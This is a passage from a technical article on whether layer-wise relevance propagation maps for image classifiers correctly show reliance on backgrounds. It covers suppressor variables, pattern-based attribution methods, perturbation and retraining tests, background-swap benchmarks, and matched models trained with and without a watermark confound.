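If the map for another class also highlights the water, the "boat" map is not evidence that the water supports "boat" in particular. It is not evidence that the model ignores the water either, since a converged map would look much the same for a model with a strong shortcut. The sensible next step is to use LRP-0 in more of the upper layers, or to change the image instead of relying on the map. A very similar class is a poor choice for the comparison because "boat" and "surfboard", for example, may both depend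 on water, and similar maps would then be correct.

If the relevance on the water differs clearly between classes, or changes when only the last layer is randomised, the upper layers influence it. A purely class-independent pattern then can't be the whole explanation, but other errors are still possible. LRP-0 passes these tests yet gives no relevance to a black background encoded as zero, and noisy maps pass easily. With a composite on a network like VGG-16, the overall brightness of the water may pass while the ripples that stand out within it do not.

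None of this settles whether the dataset causes the bright water. Shuffling the labels comes closest. If the water is just as bright in the maps of a model trained on shuffled labels, the brightness does not require a correlation between water and boats. But such a model has to memorise individual photographs, and it may well use the water to tell them apart, so the brightness need not be a method error either.

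## Backgrounds that help a model without predicting the class

Even when the labels are correct, a model can use water that doesn't help predict the class by itself. Lighting varies between photographs and changes how bright the boat looks. A model can estimate the lighting from the water and correct for it, which makes the water a suppressor.

In suppression, the model's output depends on the water even though the water isn't correlated with the label. Suppression is therefore neither a dataset correlation nor a method error, the two usual explanations for background relevance.

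### Subtracting the light

Two pixels are enough to show this. The object pixel records a signal $s$ plus the lighting $d$, and the background pixel records the lighting alone:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d .$$

The label depends only on $s$, and $d$ is independent of $s$. Both pixel values are differences from average brightness, so they can be negative. The best linear model is $f = x_1 - x_2 = s$, which removes the lighting.

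Suppose $s$ is 1 for boats and −1 for everything else, and $d$ is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The sign of the object pixel alone gives the right class in 69% of photographs. The background pixel alone does no better than chance, but the difference between the two pixels always gives the right class. Training therefore favours a model that uses the background.

The table shows the relevance for three photographs of the same boat in different light.

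| Lighting $d$ | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output | LRP-0: object | LRP-0: background | α = 1, β = 0: object | α = 1, β = 0: background |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 3 | −2 | 1 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −2 | −1 | −2 | 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The output is the same each time, but under LRP-0 the background's relevance is $-d$, so its sign depends on the lighting. Under the rule $\alpha = 1$, $\beta = 0$, the background receives all the relevance whenever $d$ is below −1, as it is in 31% of the boat photographs. Someone who saw such a map would probably suspect a shortcut and, after finding no correlation in the dataset, might blame LRP instead. But LRP-0 is exactly right about the model here, because resetting the background pixel to average brightness raises the output by 2 in the first photograph and lowers it by 2 in the third.

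A real background rarely records exactly the light that falls on the object. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, analysed a model in which the noise in the two features is merely correlated, with coefficient $c$. If the noise has standard deviations $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, the weights of the best classifier satisfy

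$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = -\,c\,\frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_2},$$

so the background has no weight only if $c = 0$. In one of their settings ($c = 0.8$, $\sigma_1^2 = 0.8$, $\sigma_2^2 = 0.5$) the ratio is −1.01, which gives the background slightly more weight than the object. Using the background raises the accuracy from 87% to 97%, and over many images LRP-0 assigns it about a third of the total absolute relevance.

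Here the signal and the light both affect the object pixel but do not affect each other, whereas in a shortcut something ties the background to the label. The background is informative only in combination with the object. For example, if the object pixel is 1, average light ($d = 0$) means that $s = 1$, but bright light ($d = 2$) means that $s = -1$.

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization*. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. Normal blood pressure depends on age, so a model needs the patient's age to interpret a reading. They suggest that the weather, or an object that partly hides the labelled one, could play the same role in photographs as age does here.

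### A property that LRP lacks

Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, proposed that a feature should count as important only if it has a statistical association with the label. Haufe and colleagues turn this into a requirement for attribution methods, the statistical association property. A method has the property if

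$$e_j \text{ indicates importance} \;\Rightarrow\; x_j \not\perp y ,$$

where $e_j$ is the importance that the method assigns to feature $x_j$, and $\not\perp$ means "is not independent of". The implication runs only one way, so a method may leave out features that predict the label but play no part in the model.

The two-pixel example already proves that LRP lacks this property. Stefan Haufe and co-workers made the underlying point in 2014 about linear models of brain-imaging data, whose weights can be large for features unrelated to what the model predicts. Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues (2017), in *Learning how to explain neural networks*, applied it to LRP. They split the input of a linear model into signal and noise, which splits the relevance in the same way. In the brightest of the three photographs, this gives

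$$(3, -2) = (1, 0) + (2, -2).$$

The first term comes from the signal and the second from the lighting. The lighting terms cancel when the model adds up its inputs, but both terms remain visible in a map because it shows each pixel separately. Kindermans and colleagues conclude that LRP does not give the correct explanation even for a linear model, and they attribute the noisy look of LRP-0 maps to these leftover lighting terms. Klaus-Robert Müller, who co-developed LRP, co-wrote both this paper and the 2021 benchmark study.

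In their 2023 paper, Wilming and colleagues derived formulas for a range of other attribution methods. Most of them, including LIME and the usual form of SHAP, also gave the suppressor non-zero importance. The methods that gave it exactly zero all used the correlations in the training data.

### Benchmarks with known suppressors

The 2021 study tested LRP on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. A class signal occupied the upper-left and lower-left corners. A distractor, whose strength varied at random regardless of class, occupied the upper-left and upper-right corners. Correlated noise covered the whole image. The upper-right corner contained no information about the class, but a model could use it to remove the distractor from the upper-left corner. Wilming and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 images for each of five signal strengths and trained linear classifiers on them. At the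 highest signal strength, the classifiers were almost always right.

LRP, both in its basic form and with $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$, gave the upper-right corner about as much relevance as the upper-left one, and much less to the lower-left corner, where the signal was free of the distractor. The study scored the maps by how well absolute relevance separates pixels associated with the label from the rest, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods that use the training data's covariances came close to 1, while LIME levelled off at about 0.6. LRP's performance was moderate. When the signal occupied only the upper-left corner, so that the classifier had to rely more on the suppressor, the precision of the affected methods dropped considerably.

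In *XAI-TRIS*, Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023) extended the approach to non-linear tasks. They placed T-shaped and L-shaped figures on 64 × 64 images and tested sixteen methods, including LRP, on up to three types of model. In one task the figures had fixed positions, while in another they could appear anywhere and in four orientations. The background was white noise, smoothed noise or a photograph. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so pixels just outside a figure can be used to estimate the noise inside it and can act as suppressors. In most cases, the maps were worse on smoothed noise than on white noise. The effect was clearest when the figures varied in position and orientation, where a smaller share of the importance fell on the figure.

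However, this comparison does not isolate suppression. The moving figures had a weight of 0.575 in the images with white noise but only 0.375 in those with smoothed noise, so they were also fainter on smoothed noise. Smoothing also changes the edges in the background, which can alter a map whether or not the model uses the background to remove noise. The linear benchmark is better evidence about suppression because the suppressor's location and use are known.

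Neither benchmark compares a suppressor with a shortcut in the same position. Clark and colleagues did so in a 2026 experiment, using a watermark that either predicted the class or was equally common in both classes. This difference explained only 3% of the variation in the watermark's LRP relevance.

### Wrong for finding shortcuts, right about the model

Wilming, Haufe and colleagues argue that a map that highlights suppressors is unsuitable for finding shortcuts. A person looking for shortcuts treats every highlighted feature as a possible correlation in the data, but the map does not distinguish features that predict the label from those that only remove noise. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a hiring model that puts weight on a protected attribute, such as sex. The model may be exploiting a link between sex and the label, or it may be subtracting the effect of sex from another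 feature so that its decisions do not depend on sex. Deleting the attribute could make the model fairer in the first case and less fair in the second.

The opposing view is that such a map is faithful, because resetting the background pixel changes the two-pixel model's output by exactly the amount LRP-0 shows. The critics partly agree. Wilming and colleagues accept in the 2021 study that maps of influence may be useful for debugging. Haufe and colleagues note that a developer who wants to remove unused inputs needs to know every feature the model uses.

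A suppressor can also cause errors. Suppose a flash keeps the light on the boat constant, so that $x_1 = s$, while the light on the water still varies. The model then outputs $s - d$. For a boat with $d = 2$ this is −1, the wrong class. The background never predicted the label, but the model relied on a stable relation between the light on the water and the light on the boat. A map that left out the background would not show this reliance.

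Part of the disagreement is about what it means to use a feature. Haufe and colleagues question whether a model uses a suppressor when the model's output is statistically independent of the suppressor. If clouds darken the whole scene, both pixels change equally and the output stays the same. If someone darkens only the water in the finished photograph, the output changes. The model can therefore be correctly described as using the water or as not using it, depending on which change is meant.

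So one side asks whether the background is associated with the label, and the other asks whether the output depends on the background pixels. No propagation rule can answer the first question from the weights and one image, because very different datasets can produce the same model. Up to scale, $x_1 - x_2$ is the best linear model for all three of these:

- $x_1 = s + d$ and $x_2 = d$, where the background is a suppressor.
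- $x_1 = s + n_1$ and $x_2 = -s + n_2$, with independent noise of equal strength, where object and background both predict the label.
- $x_1 = d$ and $x_2 = d - s$, where the object pixel is the suppressor.

The image $(3, 2)$ can occur in all three datasets, and LRP gives the same map for it each time. Each pixel is a suppressor in one of the datasets, so a method that takes only the weights and the image as input could satisfy the statistical association property here only by returning a blank map.

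### Learning the signal from training data

Attempts to remove suppressors from the map therefore use the training data. In 2014, Haufe and co-workers proposed replacing each weight of a linear model with the covariance between the corresponding feature and the model's output. In the two-pixel example, the output is $s$, which varies with the object pixel but not with the background, so the background's covariance is zero.

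Kindermans and colleagues extended this idea to deep networks. For each neuron with weights $w$, inputs $x$ and output $y$, they estimate a pattern

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{cov}[x, y]}{\sigma_y^2},$$

which describes how the inputs vary with the output. For neurons with ReLU they estimate separate patterns for positive and negative values of $y$. Their method PatternNet sends these patterns backwards through the network in place of the weights. PatternAttribution, which is closer to LRP, uses the products $w_i a_i$ instead. In the two-pixel example, $w = (1, -1)$ and $a = (1, 0)$, so the products are 1 and 0. The object receives all the relevance, whatever the light.

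Kindermans and colleagues tested attribution methods on VGG-16 by replacing 9 × 9 patches of an image with their average colour, starting with the patches each method ranked most relevant. The predicted class's probability fell much faster with PatternAttribution's ranking than with LRP-0's. This is evidence that PatternAttribution finds patches that matter to the model, but ranking suppressors highly also improves a method's score on this test, so the result does not show that PatternAttribution leaves them out.

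The guarantee for linear models no longer holds with just one more layer. In the earlier network, $h_1 = o + b$ and $h_2 = b$, so the output $h_1 - h_2$ always equals the object's activation $o$. Let $o$ and the background's activation $b$ vary independently and by the same amount. PatternAttribution passes all the relevance to $h_1$, because $h_2$ does not vary with the output. But $h_1$ varies equally with $o$ and $b$, so each receives half, whereas LRP-0 correctly assigned the background none. PatternAttribution makes this error because it separates signal from noise one neuron at a time, and the background is part of the signal for $h_1$ even though it is noise for the output.

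PatternNet and PatternAttribution showed a similar limit in the benchmarks. They were among the best methods in the linear study, but their maps for single images closely matched their average maps and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. In *XAI-TRIS* they did less well on most non-linear tasks, especially when the figures' positions varied between images. They did best where both figures appeared in every image at fixed positions, which suits a method that learns one pattern for the whole dataset.

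Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, propose a local version called PatternLocal. It approximates the model near one image with a linear function. It then measures how the features of similar training images vary with that function's output. They illustrate it with three features,

$$x_1 = s_1 + d, \qquad x_2 = s_2 - d, \qquad x_3 = d,$$

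where the label is the sign of $s_1 s_2$. The best classifier uses $(x_1 - x_3)(x_2 + x_3) = s_1 s_2$. Its gradient with respect to the suppressor $x_3$ is $s_1 - s_2$, which is rarely zero, but PatternLocal assigns $x_3$ an importance of zero. The exact zero requires that giving more weight to nearby images leaves the covariances between features unchanged. With narrow weighting, some importance would remain.

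PatternLocal clearly beat the other attribution methods on *XAI-TRIS* images with non-linear tasks, although LRP was not part of the comparison. For moving figures on smoothed noise, simple edge detectors did as well as PatternLocal or better. Gjølbye and colleagues point out that PatternLocal needs images in which each position corresponds to roughly the same thing from one image to the next, as in brain scans. Ordinary photographs of boats do not meet that condition.

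### Testing the association separately

A simpler option is to leave the attribution map unchanged and test the dataset. In the 2021 study, Wilming and colleagues suggest keeping only the features that an attribution method highlights and that an association test links to the label. Because a map can misrepresent the model, it is safer to edit the background first and check that the output changes. If it does, the background may be a shortcut if it is associated with the label, and is probably a suppressor if it is not.

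Suppose a dataset has 1,000 photographs of boats and 1,000 of other things. If water appears in 900 of the boat photographs and 100 of the others, and bright light in 500 of each, water is associated with the label but bright light is not. Covariance with the label was enough to detect an association in the linear benchmark, but photographs require a more general test. Boat photographs might tend to have either very dark or very bright water, in which case the covariance between the water's brightness and the label can be zero despite the association.

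Testing single pixels rarely works on photographs because objects appear in different positions. A pixel in the lower left may show water in one picture and a hull in the next. One can instead test a property of the whole background, such as whether it contains water, or train a second classifier on backgrounds alone and see whether it beats chance. The second test is reliable only if the cut-out does not reveal the object's shape.

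An association between the background and the label also does not prove that the model exploits it. Wilming and colleagues expect that real suppressors will often be slightly related to the label. Suppose the background pixel also contains a tenth of the signal, so that $x_2 = d + 0.1s$. With the earlier values for $s$ and $d$, its correlation with the label is 0.05, which a test on a few thousand images would usually detect. The model $x_1 - x_2$ now outputs $0.9s$ and still always finds the right class. It subtracts a feature that is positively correlated with "boat", whereas a model using that feature as a shortcut would add it. If the correlation disappeared, the output would return to $s$. Comparing the direction of the association with the direction of the model's response can reveal such cases.

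The test fails altogether when features carry information only jointly. In the three-feature example by Gjølbye and colleagues, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ together determine the class, but each alone is independent of the label. One of the *XAI-TRIS* tasks has the same problem. Every image contains two figures, each either brighter or darker than the background, and the class depends on whether they match. The benchmark treats the pixels of the two figures as the correct answer and equates them with the pixels that depend on the label. But each pixel alone has the same distribution in both classes, so a test of single pixels would reject the figures along with the background.

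Testing combinations of features recovers the figures but can again count suppressors as informative. In the original two-pixel example, the object and background together predict the label better than the object alone, so a test based on this improvement would count the background as informative.

Sometimes the data alone cannot show whether the object or the background is the suppressor. Suppose an image has one object pixel and one background pixel, each black or white, and the class is "boat" whenever they differ. If all four combinations are equally common, neither pixel is associated with the label on its own. One can describe the background as a suppressor that sets the shade against which the boat stands out. But swapping the two pixels leaves every statistic of the dataset the same, so the object fits that description equally well. Choosing between them requires knowing how the images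 were produced.

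## Changing the background and measuring the model's output

The direct way to find out whether a classifier uses the water in a photograph is to change the water and compute the logit again, much as Lapuschkin and colleagues did when they cut the copyright tag out of a horse photograph. The simplest measure is the leave-one-out effect of a feature $i$,

$$\mathrm{LOO}_i = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus i}),$$

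where $x_{\setminus i}$ is the input without that feature. You and colleagues point out that this effect is always implementation invariant, because it depends only on the function a network computes. The drawback is cost, since every feature needs its own forward pass. For the single pixels of a 224 × 224 image that means 50,176 extra passes, but a question about the background as a whole takes only one.

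Testing the model without the water is hard because every photograph has a background. Something else must replace the water, and the choice of replacement affects the result.

### Replacing regions in order of relevance

Region perturbation uses this idea to test a whole attribution map. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) extended the idea from flipping single black-and-white pixels to replacing regions of colour photographs.

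1. Divide the image into squares of 9 × 9 pixels and rank them by relevance, highest first.
2. Replace every pixel in the top square with a random value and record the class score.
3. Do the same to the next square, keeping the earlier replacements, until 100 squares (15.7% of the image) are gone.
4. Repeat the procedure with the squares in random order.
5. Average over many images and compare how far the score fell.

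The summary measure is the area over the perturbation curve,

$$\mathrm{AOPC} = \frac{1}{L+1}\left\langle \sum_{k=0}^{L} \left( f(x^{(0)}) - f(x^{(k)}) \right) \right\rangle,$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the image after $k$ replacements, $L$ is the number of replacements and the angle brackets stand for the average over images. Suppose a score of 10 falls to 6, 4 and 3 when the most relevant squares go first, and to 9, 8 and 6 in random order. The two areas are (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25 and (0 + 1 + 2 + 4)/4 = 1.75, so the map has found squares that matter more than average.

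Samek and colleagues ran the test on 5,040 images from each of three collections, one of objects and two of scenes. LRP's ranking lowered the score more than rankings from the gradient or from deconvolution, an older method that sends activations backwards through the network. The gradient did worse than random order on one of the scene collections. All methods had a smaller lead over random order on scenes, according to Samek and colleagues because cluttered scenes contain evidence almost everywhere, so random squares hit some of it too.

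The test checks only the order of the squares, not how much relevance each one gets, which is a serious gap for the background question. A map that gives the water 10% of the relevance gets the same score as one that gives it 40% if both rank the squares in the same order. The test also stops after the top squares, which helps explain why maps that barely depend on a network's last layers can still do well.

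Ranking and replacing only background squares, and comparing the result with that of replacing random background squares, makes this test more useful here. It also helps to replace the *least* relevant squares first. If the map gives the water no relevance but the score drops as soon as the water is replaced, the map fails to show that the model depends on the water.

### What to put in place of the water

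Samek and colleagues chose random noise because they count a region as highly relevant if replacing its content in arbitrary ways lowers the score, and they did not want the result to depend on a specialised way of removing information. But noise can itself change the score. Suppose a network's boat logit gains 3 points from the hull, loses up to 2 for dense fine texture such as foliage, and is unaffected by calm water. Replacing the water with plain grey leaves the logit at 3, but replacing it with noise lowers the logit to 1, because the noise is itself dense fine texture.

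In pixel flipping, the version of the test that replaces single pixels, the score falls partly because information disappears and partly because the altered image is unlike anything in the training data. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) counts this among the most fatal flaws of pixel flipping.

A plain colour avoids the texture but may hide little of the background. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of colouring over image segments and found that filling each segment with its own average colour hid less information than using one colour for all of them. The difference grew with the number of segments, since small segments are already nearly uniform. Calm water is an extreme case, because it looks almost the same when filled with its average colour. Painting a black background black changes nothing. If the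 encoding also stores black as zero, LRP-0 assigns that background no relevance, so the map and the test will both show no effect from the background even if the model depends on it.

Blurring a lake removes the ripples but keeps the blue and the horizon, so it tests only whether the model relies on fine detail. Inpainting fills a hole using the surrounding image. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020) uses a simple version of it in pixel flipping to avoid visual artefacts. Inpainting works well for removing small things like a tag or a dog, but it tends to fill a hole in a lake with more water.

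The remaining option is a real background from another photograph. It has natural texture, but it also leaves a seam around the object, has light from the wrong direction, and can itself affect the model's output. Moving a boat from water to a road, for example, could lower the boat logit because the water is gone or because the road is there. The test therefore needs several new backgrounds and a control that replaces the original water with water from another photograph. If the control lowers the logit by 1 and the road lowers it by 3, about 2 points of the road's effect can be attributed to the kind of background, and the rest to the cut-and-paste or the particular scene.

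Measurements on partly edited images may also be unreliable. In *DECAF*, Lei You (2026) used pairs of images showing the same object on two backgrounds. Both images in a pair started from the same blurred picture and became clear in steps, while the method tracked the difference between the model's scores for the two. In one version the whole picture sharpened gradually, and in the other it appeared patch by patch. The final images were the same in both versions, but the total response along the way was almost 80% larger with patches. The part that agreed in direction with the final difference hardly changed, while the response from pairs whose final difference was negligible more than quadrupled.

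Region perturbation also changes the image one patch at a time, so a steep drop in the model's output partway through may have little to do with what the whole background contributes. It is safer to compare outputs after the whole background has been changed.

### Retraining after removal

Another way to deal with unnatural edits is to train a network on the edited images. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposes this method and calls it ROAR, for "remove and retrain". ROAR computes a relevance map for every training and test image, replaces a fixed share of each image's pixels, starting with the most relevant, then trains a new network on the altered images and measures its accuracy. The benchmark trains five networks for each attribution method and each share of pixels. Because these networks are trained on altered images, the unnatural look of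 the test images can't explain a low accuracy.

However, ROAR tests a retrained model rather than the original. Suppose a classifier recognises boats only by the water, although every photograph also shows a clear hull. If the water is removed and the model is retrained, it learns to use the hull and accuracy stays high. This correctly indicates that the task doesn't require water, even though the original classifier used only the water. *GANMEX* (2020) makes the same distinction, describing ROAR as more of an indicator of whether a method finds the key features of the dataset.

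Redundancy can hide the importance of removed pixels. In a test on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) removed pixels selected by Integrated Gradients, Guided Backpropagation or DeepSHAP and found that accuracy held until 70% of the image's pixels were gone. These methods may have selected unimportant pixels, or pixels whose information was also available elsewhere. The ROAR paper itself notes that accuracy might not drop until all the variables in a redundant set are removed.

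A drop in accuracy doesn't prove that the background is correlated with the label either. In the earlier two-pixel example, where the background records only the lighting, retraining without it would reduce accuracy from 100% to 69%. Accuracy can also stay high when the background is correlated with the label. If the holes in the boat photographs are shaped like lakes, the new network can recognise boats by the holes.

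### Boat and water, together and apart

To judge how much relevance the water should get, we need the model's output for four cases: boat and water, boat alone, water alone, and neither. Suppose the boat logits are as follows:

| | Water | Neutral background |
|---|---|---|
| Boat | 5 | 3 |
| No boat | 2.5 | 0 |

The water adds 5 − 3 = 2 points when the boat is present and 2.5 when the boat is absent. Its average effect is 2.25 of the 5 points, or 45%. By the same calculation, the boat's average effect is 2.75 points, or 55%. A map that gives the water 80% of the relevance assigns it 4 points, more than it adds in either situation, so the map overstates the water's effect.

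The figure of 45% is still a convention. The interaction between boat and water is

$$5 - 3 - 2.5 + 0 = -0.5 ,$$

which means that together they add half a point less than they do separately. Leave-one-out effects come to 2.5 for the boat and 2 for the water, half a point short of the logit. The effects of each part alone come to 3 and 2.5, half a point too many. LRP has to distribute exactly 5 points if conservation holds, so it must put the half point somewhere, and nothing in the four logits determines where. Averaging over both orders, as the Shapley value from game theory does, splits it evenly. Any share for the water between 40% and 50% is defensible.

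This range widens as the interaction grows. If the logit is 5 for a boat on water and 0 for the other three combinations, the water adds 5 points with the boat and nothing without it. Any share from 0 to 100% for the water is then compatible with the model's behaviour, so even the map with 80% on the water can't be shown to be wrong. The same is true if the boat and the water can each produce the full 5 points alone. The four logits can show that a map is wrong only when the interaction is small enough.

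They also depend on what counts as neutral. If the picture with neither boat nor water had a logit of 1, boat and water would account for only 4 of the 5 points, while an LRP map would still distribute all 5.

### Swapping backgrounds in photographs

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, built such combinations from real photographs. They grouped ImageNet images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and vehicle, cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm and pasted them onto new backgrounds. In the Mixed-Same set, the new background comes from another image of the same class, and in Mixed-Rand it comes from an image of a random class. Both sets contain pasted objects, so editing artefacts have little effect on the difference in accuracy between them, which is called the background gap.

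The table shows the accuracy of ResNet-50, in percent, after training on all of ImageNet or only on the images of the nine classes.

| Training data | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 96.2 | 82.3 | 76.3 | 6.0 |
| Nine classes | 96.3 | 89.9 | 75.6 | 14.3 |

The ImageNet model's accuracy is 19.9 points lower on random backgrounds than on the original photographs. Most of that loss, 13.9 points, also appears in the control, where the new background comes from another image of the same class. Some of the loss in the control may reflect real use of the background, because a dog photographed on a lawn can end up on a sofa from another dog's photograph, but much of it could come from the editing.

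Across architectures, the gap was 6 to 14 points for models trained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes. Xiao and colleagues also searched for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects they found one that made the model predict the background's class. This result measures vulnerability and is weak evidence about ordinary photographs. In a separate experiment, models trained on backgrounds alone reached about 40 to 50% accuracy, compared with 11% for guessing, so the dataset's backgrounds do predict the label.

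In a follow-up, *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) used a scale of distance between object and background instead of two kinds of background. They pasted objects from 918 ImageNet classes onto 1,137 backgrounds and tested 35 models. They measured the distance between an object's class and a background's original class by comparing the weights that ten trained classifiers use for the two classes. Accuracy fell steadily with distance in every model, by about 9 to 19 points from the most similar pairs to the most dissimilar. A minority of backgrounds, more often human surroundings than nature scenes, had the opposite effect.

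Bersch and colleagues also tested objects and backgrounds separately. Accuracy for objects on black, white or noise was about 12 to 16 points lower than for the original photographs, with little difference among the three. Given only the backgrounds, six models predicted the right class 13.3% of the time on average, far above chance with 1,000 classes. The researchers removed the objects by inpainting under human supervision, because automatic inpainting often left duplicated textures or remnants of the object. The decline with distance persisted after they controlled for the object's size and position and, in a separate sample, for visible seams. They could not fully separate the effect of meaning from that of visual fit, such as whether an object's lighting suits the scene.

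*The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) shows how much a background swap can change a model's output even when the type of background stays the same. Using 23,176 composites of birds on different backgrounds, it compares swaps to the other type of background with control swaps within a type, keeping the bird, its position and its size fixed. For three vision-language encoders, changing the type moved the score margin only 1.67, 1.56 and 1.39 times as much as the control did. Without the control, much of the effect of any new scene would have looked like an effect of the background type. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) adds a different check, comparing each image with a version on a random natural background and with one on a neutral background. If the two comparisons agree, the result does not depend on one donor photograph.

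Collecting photographs of the same class in common and uncommon places avoids the need to edit images. *A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (2026) describes CounterAnimal, a benchmark that does this for animals. But the animals themselves also differ between the two groups, for instance in pose or distance from the camera.

Accuracy can also change when the logit that a map explains does not. Suppose a boat has a logit of 5 on both water and a road, while the logit for "car" rises from 1 on water to 6 on the road. The prediction changes to "car", although the background did not affect the boat logit. Bersch and colleagues found many near misses in one vision transformer. When it misclassified an object but many image patches still pointed to the object's class, that class was among the final top five 98.7% of the time. A test of a map should therefore record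 the logit that the map explains and, if another class becomes the top prediction, include a map of the difference between the two logits.

### LRP and leave-one-out in transformers

LRP-0 matches leave-one-out effects in linear networks, and You and colleagues measured how closely the two agree in BERT, a transformer for text. They masked one word or word piece at a time, recorded the change in the logit and correlated these changes with LRP relevance. They used two LRP variants, AttnLRP and the older CP-LRP. AttnLRP sends relevance through the attention weights, which determine how strongly each token draws on the others, while CP-LRP treats these weights as constants.

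| Variant | Correlation, single sentences | Correlation, longer film reviews | Deletion score, single sentences | Deletion score, longer film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.83 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.79 | 6.75 |
| Leave-one-out | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 3.14 |

You et al. attribute part of the disagreement to the softmax function, which makes the attention weights add up to 1. When a token's attention scores are all the same, its weights are equal instead of zero, so AttnLRP can spread relevance over inputs whose removal would hardly change the output. Treating the weights as constants helped most in the middle and later layers. The same mechanism could put relevance on background patches in a vision transformer, but the study used BERT and a small model for digits.

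On deletion scores, however, both LRP variants did better than leave-one-out itself, by a wide margin on the longer reviews. These scores come from the same kind of test as region perturbation, and measure how much more the logit falls when the most relevant words are removed first than when the least relevant are. Redundancy is a likely reason for the result. If a review contains both "dreadful" and "awful", masking one may change the logit little, even though masking both changes it a lot. A low correlation with leave-one-out therefore doesn't prove method error. You et al. also caution that masking may produce unnatural inputs.

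### Choosing rules and confirming suspects by intervention

Researchers can use these tests to choose a propagation rule without assuming that relevance belongs on the object. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026) did this in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models* for transformers that classify cells by their active genes. They masked genes in both orders and subtracted one area under the curve from the other, which reduces the influence of unnatural inputs because both orders involve them. AttnLRP scored higher than the rule with constant attention weights on two models (1.283 against 1.198, and 5.140 against 4.948), but lower on a third (0.945 against 1.085). They then used the higher-scoring rule for each model.

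In a related model, one input channel was removed and the changes in the output were compared with that channel's relevance. The rank correlation had an absolute value of 0.814. The data are not images, but the procedure can also be applied to photographs, and the mixed result is a reason to repeat it for each network. A rule that scores best on average in the masking test can still misstate the background's share of the relevance, because the test depends only on the relevance ranking.

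Interventions can also start from a suspected pattern in the dataset. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) searched for surface patterns associated with particular labels in a set of sentence pairs, labeled by whether one sentence follows from the other or contradicts it. A language model then rewrote examples to remove a pattern while preserving the relation between the sentences, and a program checked that the pattern was gone. Of ten patterns, BERT used nine and RoBERTa, a similar model, used six. Neither model used one pattern that had an odds ratio of 10 with its label. The equivalent in photographs would be a background that nearly always appears with boats but has no effect on the boat logit.

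The same method found no exploited patterns in film reviews, even though the patterns it tested were opinion words. Ravuru and Srivastava expected this, because such words are part of the task. But the edits had to preserve the meaning, so an edit could replace one negative word with another. The result therefore shows only that the model can do without particular opinion words, not that it ignores opinion words altogether.

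### What a change in the output proves

If the boat logit falls when the water is removed, and falls clearly more than when the water is replaced with other water, the model uses the water in that photograph. This conclusion does not rely on LRP. It also does not establish that water is correlated with the boat label in the dataset, since a suppressor changes the output without being correlated with the label. Counting can confirm a correlation, but whether that correlation is spurious depends on where the model will be used.

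A change in the output confirms the relevance map only if its sign and rough size also match the relevance assigned to the background, within the range that the interaction allows.

If the water is bright in the map but replacing it leaves the logit unchanged, that single edit is not enough to show that LRP is at fault. Some of Lei You's pairs had final scores that differed by less than 0.02 but still reacted strongly when other corruptions altered the background. The test should therefore use several kinds of replacement, such as grey, blur and several real scenes. The control swaps indicate which changes are too small to count. If swapping one stretch of water for another moves the logit by 0.4 in either direction, a change of 0.3 means little.

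If the logit stays the same under all of these changes, method error is the likely explanation, unless the model has redundant cues. A hull, a harbour wall and the water might each be enough to bring the boat logit to 5. Removing any one of them would then leave the logit unchanged, and a map that divides the 5 points among all three would be reasonable. One can test for redundancy by removing the cues in combination, including the boat itself, or by putting the water behind an object of another class and checking whether the boat logit rises. Testing every combination of three cues takes eight images, and each further cue doubles that number.

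## Training matched models with and without a background correlation

Swapping the background shows whether one classifier uses the water, but not whether the map would have looked different for a classifier with no reason to use it. Testing that requires a second classifier whose training data differ in one respect. Water is correlated with the label "boat" in one training set and equally common with and without boats in the other. Both classifiers then receive the same test photographs, so any consistent difference between their maps must come from training. If the maps are equally bright on the water although only one classifier relies on it, the brightness is not evidence of a shortcut.

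The comparison is informative only if the first classifier learned the shortcut. Researchers usually check this by testing that classifier on data without the correlation.

### Cats, dogs and a watermark

Clark and colleagues ran this experiment with LRP. They made three datasets from 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 × 128 pixels. In the confounded set, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats have a translucent watermark, a light logo with lettering near the top of the picture. In the balanced set, half of each class has the watermark, and in the third set no pictures have it. The logo and lettering cover 1,983 pixels, about 12% of the image, so they are far more conspicuous than the small copyright tag on the PASCAL VOC horses.

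They trained 25 small convolutional networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table gives the average AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5.

| Training set | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
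|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
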